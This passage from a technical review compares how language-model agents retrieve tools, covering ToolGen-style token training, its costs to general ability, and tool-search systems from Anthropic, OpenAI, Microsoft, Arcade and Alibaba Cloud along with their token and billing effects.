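| Gemma 3 4B, two-part codes | 23.6% | 20.4% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, varied exercises and LoRA | 44.8% | 41.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.1% | 61.7% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.5% | 66.3% | 71.2% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The model in the first row almost always found a correct tool for G1 requests but answered questions about its tools at close to chance. Hathidara and colleagues compare it to a lookup table. Retrieval training rewards a model only for linking a request to a token, so the model can learn that "odds" and "matches" go with a particular token without learning which sports the tool covers. The version trained on short requests was even better at retrieval on the short test, but it got only 26.0% of the four-option questions right.

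A model that answers a question about a tool incorrectly may therefore still retrieve the tool. It may also have learned something about the tool's function, because training may have damaged its ability to answer questions of any kind. After ToolGen's training, Llama-3-8B's score on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell from 50.3% to 20.1%. After such a drop, a model would probably fail questions about tools regardless of what it had learned. The question format also matters, since Qwen3.5-4B did well on the four-option questions but no better than chance on the yes-or-no ones. Asking the same questions with the tool's definition in the prompt would help separate missing knowledge from a lost ability to answer.

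Learning the definitions does help with some unfamiliar requests. Wang and colleagues trained a version of ToolGen to retrieve tools for G1 requests only, then tested it on G2 and G3. Its NDCG@5 was 55.4 on G2 and 50.0 on G3, compared with 19.4 and 18.2 when they skipped the first stage, in which the model learns the definitions. This gap would be hard to explain if the model had learned only links between request wording and tokens.

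Across 14 models, those that answered more four-option questions correctly before retrieval training did better on the short requests afterward (correlation 0.79). However, the models came from three base models, and a stronger base model could be better at both.

The loss of knowledge is also avoidable. It was small or absent when Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 3 12B were trained with ToolGen's method. *TRACE* (2026), a follow-up on 8,283 business tools, trains the model to write out its reasoning before listing tool tokens. Accuracy on factual questions rose by 3 to 9 points during retrieval training. Recall was about 86% in one product line and 60% in the other, compared with 27% and 52% for an embedding model. TRACE also avoids a wide beam search, which its developers consider too slow for live use.

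### Adding tools, removing them and forgetting

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ToolGen cannot use a completely new tool. To add one, the model needs a new token and more training, whereas an embedding retriever needs only a new vector. However, *LoSemB* (2025) found that embedding retrievers perform worse as the share of unseen tools grows.

Training on new tools can make a model forget old ones. *TInR* (2026) tested a single update, in which a model learned a second group of tools while rehearsing 50 examples from the first. Its accuracy rose from 15.5% to 59.1% on the new group and fell only from 60.6% to 58.3% on the old one. *TokMem* (2025) added tools ten at a time over five rounds. Fine-tuning caused sharp drops on earlier tools even with rehearsal, while training only the new tokens caused mild declines. *ParaTool* (2026) trains a separate set of parameters for each tool so that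 developers can plug tools in, but another module still has to learn how to combine them.

Removing a tool should be easier, because a developer can take its token off the permitted list. This works only if the system restricts the model's output to that list, since the model may otherwise still generate the old token.

Small changes to a tool may not require retraining, because ToolGen and TInR both read the current definition before filling in the inputs. In the TInR experiments, accuracy fell only from 61.3% to 58.3% after GPT-5 edited the names and descriptions of tools and parameters. A change in what a tool does is harder to handle, because the model would still link the tool's token to the old requests.

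The training can also damage the model's other abilities. Llama-3-8B's average score on six general tests fell from 63.8 to 26.9 after ToolGen's training, and its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 49.3 to 1.7. Mixing in an equal amount of general instruction data raised the average to 67.4 and the share of ToolBench tasks solved from 53.3% to 58.8%. Using fewer new tokens may also help. Fang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, at 6.3 for the original Llama model, 25.4 for ToolWeaver and 104.5 for ToolGen.

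## Reports from tool search in commercial use

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Arcade and Alibaba Cloud all run systems that let an agent search for tools during a task, and each has published measurements of its own product. Each company benefits commercially from good results, and most of the test data is private. But these companies can measure things that research benchmarks leave out, such as bills and real customer requests.

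### How Anthropic's search works

Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the current documentation, describes a search that Claude runs whenever it needs a tool it does not have:

1. The developer sends every tool definition with each request but marks most of them as deferred, which keeps them out of Claude's prompt.
2. Claude sees only the search tool and the definitions that the developer left unmarked. Anthropic suggests leaving the three to five most-used tools unmarked.
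3. When Claude needs another tool, it writes a search. One version takes a pattern such as `.*weather.*`, which matches any text containing "weather". The other takes a query in ordinary language and ranks tools by BM25.
4. Anthropic's servers search the names and descriptions of the tools and their parameters, and return up to five matches unless Claude asks for more.
5. The servers add the full definitions of those tools to the conversation. Claude can call them immediately or in later turns.

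Neither version uses embeddings, though developers can add their own embedding search. When a pattern matches nothing, Claude receives an empty list, which indicates that the search failed, whereas an embedding search would give no such indication.

Anthropic also advises developers to start tool names with the service's name, as in `slack_`, so that one search can match all of that service's tools. For the login-bug request, a search for "slack" could return `slack_list_channels` along with `slack_post_message`, even if Claude had not yet determined that it needed a channel ID.

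Anthropic's tool search accepts up to 10,000 deferred tools per request, enough for Arcade's catalogue. It is on by default in the company's software kit for building agents. When the kit shortens a long conversation, it can remove tool definitions that Claude found earlier, and Anthropic notes that Claude then has to search for them again.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that tool search raised accuracy in internal tests with large tool libraries from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. It did not publish the tasks or the number of tools. The gain was much smaller for the newer model and could be smaller still for today's strongest models. Anthropic's current documentation, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, gives no newer accuracy figures. In GatewayBench, which none of these companies ran, GPT-5.4 did about as well with the full list of tools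 as with search.

### OpenAI's and Microsoft's designs

OpenAI introduced its tool search with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI's *Tool search* recommends grouping tools into "namespaces", such as `crm` for customer records. The prompt lists every group's name and description from the start, and the model loads the groups it needs. This resembles AnyTool's browsing more than a ranked search. The model always has an overview of the available kinds of tools, but the prompt still grows with the pool. OpenAI advises keeping each group to fewer than ten tools, so Arcade's catalogue would need more than 800 group descriptions. Developers can also run the search themselves and return the results to the model.

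OpenAI tested tool search on 250 tasks from the MCP Atlas benchmark, with 36 MCP servers connected. Search used 47% fewer total tokens than listing every tool, with the same accuracy. OpenAI did not report the difference in cost.

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, also keeps tool names and descriptions visible to the model and loads only the parameters on request, according to Visual Studio Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026). GitHub had earlier described a system that used embeddings to choose among groups of tools. That system covered 94.5% of the tools needed, compared with 87.5% when a language model chose and 69.0% for a fixed list, according to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us.

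Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building agents, shows the agent two tools in place of most of the catalogue. Microsoft's *Tool search* explains that `tool_search` finds tools and `call_tool` runs them. `call_tool` is necessary because many agent programs reject calls to tools that were not on the original list. Foundry also tracks which tools each user calls most and lists those directly, so the agent can call them without searching. The feature is in preview, and Microsoft's *Enable tool search in a toolbox (preview)* advises against using it in production.

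On ToolRet without instructions, Foundry's word-based search averaged 42.3% recall@10, compared with 28.4% for BM25 and 44.5% for the best reranker in Shi and colleagues' test. Foundry's search cut token use by more than 60% with 50 tools and more than 97% with 1,000.

The search did worse when tool descriptions lacked the words users choose. For example, a user who asks for a "dashboard" may need a tool called `execute_query`, whose description mentions only running a database query. Foundry lets developers add search terms that the model never sees. Microsoft reports that such terms improved end-to-end accuracy by about 55%, to within about 4% of the accuracy with the full catalogue. If both percentages are relative, an agent using the untuned search was about 62% as accurate as one that received every tool. In Anthropic's tests, however, search improved accuracy over providing every tool,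 so the effect evidently depends on the catalogue, the model and the quality of the descriptions.

### Competitors' tests of Anthropic's search

Arcade.dev, which sells a competing product, loaded 4,027 tools into the test version of Anthropic's tool search and tried 25 simple requests, such as posting a message to a Slack channel. The right tool appeared in the results for 14 requests (56%) with pattern matching and 16 (64%) with BM25. The searches missed some commonly needed tools, including `Gmail_SendEmail` and `Slack_SendMessage`.

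With only 25 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the BM25 result runs from about 45% to 80%. At least one failure looks like a labelling problem, since the search returned `Youtube_SearchForVideos` when the expected answer was `Youtube_SearchVideos`. Arcade did not run its own search on the same requests.

Another competitor, Stacklok, did include its own product. It reports that its system selected the right tool 94% of the time, compared with 34% for Anthropic's. StackOne, a third vendor, attributes the 34% to BM25. The table compares these results with two other companies' tests of BM25.

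| Test | Tools | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackOne | 270 | Right tool ranked first | 14% |
| StackOne | 270 | Right tool in the top five | 87% |
| Stacklok | 2,792 | Right tool selected | 34% |
| Li and colleagues (Alibaba Cloud) | 3,616 | Right tool in the top 15 | 68% |
| Arcade.dev | 4,027 | Right tool in the results | 64% |

All five rows concern BM25, but the results range from 14% to 87%. The tests differ too much in their tool pools, requests and definitions of success for a buyer to compare products across them.

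### Arcade's 8,252 tools behind three

Arcade's own system gives the agent three tools in place of the catalogue. `SelectTools` takes one or more task descriptions and returns the five best tools for each, `UseTool` runs one of them, and `ListApps` shows which applications the user has connected. Including a fourth tool for authorising access, the tool definitions take up 993 tokens, compared with 1.76 million for the full catalogue. The system removes any tool that the company or its access rules do not allow before ranking the rest, so a company that has approved only GitHub would never receive a GitLab tool.

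The search combines BM25 with embeddings and then applies a reranker. A `SelectTools` call takes about 1.4 seconds at the median, far longer than the ranking itself takes. On ToolRet, Partee and colleagues report that the top ten results contained the whole gold set for 45.2% of requests, compared with 28.8% for BM25 in the same set-up. Arcade had fine-tuned both of its models on tasks paired with tools. The paper does not say where those examples came from, so some may overlap with ToolRet's sources.

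The system appeared to do much better in complete work sessions. The researchers gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 30 tasks that involved services such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira, and repeated them eleven times. The first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions, or 93%.

However, these searches covered only 100 tools, because the researchers were comparing search with a fixed list of the same 100. An agent could also describe several tasks in one search, and with six descriptions it could receive up to 30 definitions, nearly a third of the pool. The 93% is therefore weak evidence of how well search works on the full catalogue.

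Most of the misses came from how the agent split the task, not from the ranking. Ranking errors would probably make up a larger share in a pool 80 times as large, with more similar tools.

### Alibaba Cloud's gateway

Li and colleagues described Alibaba Cloud's system in July 2026, when it had been running for eight months in five regions. Some of its users had connected on the order of 10,000 tools. The system merges BM25 and embedding results by reciprocal rank fusion, as PayPal's does, and uses no fine-tuning.

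With 3,616 tools, its recall@15 was 98.2%, well above that of embeddings alone or BM25 alone (67.7%). The researchers attribute the difference to the mixture of language in cloud tools. Embeddings match users' paraphrases, while BM25 matches exact product names and parameters. Retrieval took 202 to 243 milliseconds in pools of hundreds to about 10,000 tools.

Li and colleagues chose 15 candidates using the same formula as Lumer and colleagues. With five candidates, the model chose correctly 87.6% of the time when the target was among them, but the target was often missing, so overall accuracy was only 75.7%. Overall accuracy peaked at 81.4% with 15 candidates. Raising the number to 50 would have lowered it by only about 1.5 percentage points, so in this catalogue a list that was too short reduced accuracy much more than one that was too long.

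Customers also sent requests that benchmarks rarely include. Some consisted only of an identifier, such as a server ID, which shares neither words nor meaning with a tool description. In one set of recorded requests, recall@15 was 80.8%. Having a language model rewrite the requests raised it only to 82.4%, because the model couldn't match ID formats to kinds of resource. Adding rules that matched them raised recall to 99.5%. A program that extracted the rules from the tool descriptions reached 99.7%.

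Searches with high recall for the target tool still often missed other tools the agent needed to call first. For instance, to attach a routing table to a subnet, an agent may first have to create the virtual network, the subnet and the table. In a pool of 3,616 tools, a single search returned all the prerequisites for 24.5% of requests, and letting the agent search again raised this to 56.1%. For chains of five or more tools, neither method found a complete set.

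Alibaba works out the chains in advance from the tools' parameters and adds the whole chain to the results. This found every prerequisite in the test, but the perfect score is weak evidence because the required chains seem to come from the same parameter links that the system uses to find them. The approach also suits Alibaba's catalogue particularly well, since one company's APIs are likely to use the same name for the same ID.

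### Why saved tokens differ from saved money

Most of these companies report savings in tokens, but providers don't charge the same price for every token. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, give a formula for the cost of using Claude. Its input part is:

```
input cost = price × (uncached tokens + 1.25 × tokens written to the cache
                      + 0.1 × tokens read from the cache)
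```

An agent that sent 100 definitions of Arcade's average length, about 21,000 tokens, with each of 25 model calls would send 525,000 tokens of definitions in total. The first call would write them to the cache for the price of 26,250 ordinary tokens, and the other 24 would read them back for the combined price of 50,400. Removing the definitions would therefore save the price of about 77,000 ordinary tokens, or 15% of the price of 525,000.

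Searching also costs money, because each search usually adds a model call that has to read the conversation again. Rereading a 100,000-token conversation costs as much as 10,000 uncached tokens, even when all of it is in the cache. The agent's query and the definitions it finds add to the cost.

The position of the new definitions matters even more, because a cache covers only the unchanged beginning of a prompt. If a retriever put a new shortlist at the start for every message, the provider would have to process the whole conversation again each time. Writing 100,000 tokens to the cache costs as much as 125,000 ordinary tokens, while reading them costs as much as 10,000. This could easily make the retriever more expensive than a fixed list of 100 tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Visual Studio Code avoid the problem by adding newly found tools later in the conversation.

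Agents that work in long sessions depend heavily on the cache. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) examined 15.3 billion prompt tokens from one organisation's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The cache supplied 99.3% of them, which reduced the cost by 88.6%.

#### What Arcade's search saved

Partee and colleagues measured both tokens and bills, comparing search with the fixed list of 100 tools.

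| Agent | Change in input tokens | Change in bill | Sessions completed, search | Sessions completed, fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | −17.2% | −5.5% | 276 of 327 | 273 of 327 |
| Claude Code | −39.6% | −21.8% | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Bills fell by an average of 13.6% with the two agents weighted equally, and there was no clear change in the number of sessions completed. The saving for Codex alone is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a 12.0% saving to a 1.3% increase.

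Much of the Claude Code saving came from shortening large tool results rather than from search. In those runs, Arcade's search system also replaced any result over 14 kilobytes with a short digest. Bills fell by 40.0% on tasks chosen for their large results but by only 7.9% on the 21 tasks that Codex had also attempted. The saving from search alone was therefore probably closer to 5% to 8%.

Codex sessions with one search used 28.2% less input at the median, while those with three searches used 32.3% more. On short tasks with 8 to 37 tools available, search increased input by 22.0%.

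Partee and colleagues estimate from a model of typical sessions that a fixed list is cheaper than search below about 25 to 28 tools. Longer definitions would lower that threshold, because each tool left out would save more. The median Arcade customer's list starts with 30 tools, so many customers would save little money by switching to search. They would gain access to more tools, but a comparison on the same 100 tools cannot measure that benefit.

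#### Fewer tokens and a higher bill

Weinberger and Hozez, who work for the cost-optimisation company PointFive, found that compressing the results that tools returned to Claude Code could raise the bill. The most aggressive method removed 38.4% of the tokens in those results, but the average bill rose by 6.8%. Compression can remove details that the agent needs, and the agent then spends extra turns looking for them.

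This result doesn't apply directly to tool search, because tool results made up only 3.3% of the cost in the sessions studied, while the system prompt and tool definitions together made up 74.7%. Deferring definitions could therefore save far more than compressing results. But it carries the same risk, since an agent that fails to find a tool also takes extra turns to search.

### Failures the companies don't report

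In recorded real use, customers' requests are spread unevenly. Li and colleagues grouped one set of recorded requests by meaning and found that the ten largest of the 224 groups made up 80.2% of the traffic. Reusing recent search results for similar requests cut the average waiting time by up to 60%. A benchmark that counts each kind of request equally would not reveal that opportunity.

The same pattern can hide failures. A search that worked for those ten groups and failed for the other 214 would still succeed about 80% of the time. An average over all traffic gives very little weight to requests for rarely used tools, but Microsoft points out that these tools are often needed in high-stakes moments, such as replacing a password or recovering from a failed software release.

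Arcade recorded 0.12 searches per tool call over 30 days of customer use, which doesn't measure how many searches succeeded. Alibaba measured recall on recorded requests, but none of the five companies reports how many customers' tasks failed because a tool was missing, or how often an agent used a wrong tool after a failed search.

Outsiders can't easily check these companies' results. Arcade's session tests require its own gateway, and Alibaba's main test used its own catalogue and customers' requests. PayPal's search found the right tool in its top five for 95.6% of requests, but the internal test set had only 45 requests.

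Microsoft and Arcade both used ToolRet, but even their scores are not directly comparable. BM25 had an average recall@10 of 33.2% in Arcade's set-up and 28.4% in the published results that Microsoft used for comparison. This 4.8-point difference is about a third of Microsoft's reported lead over BM25.
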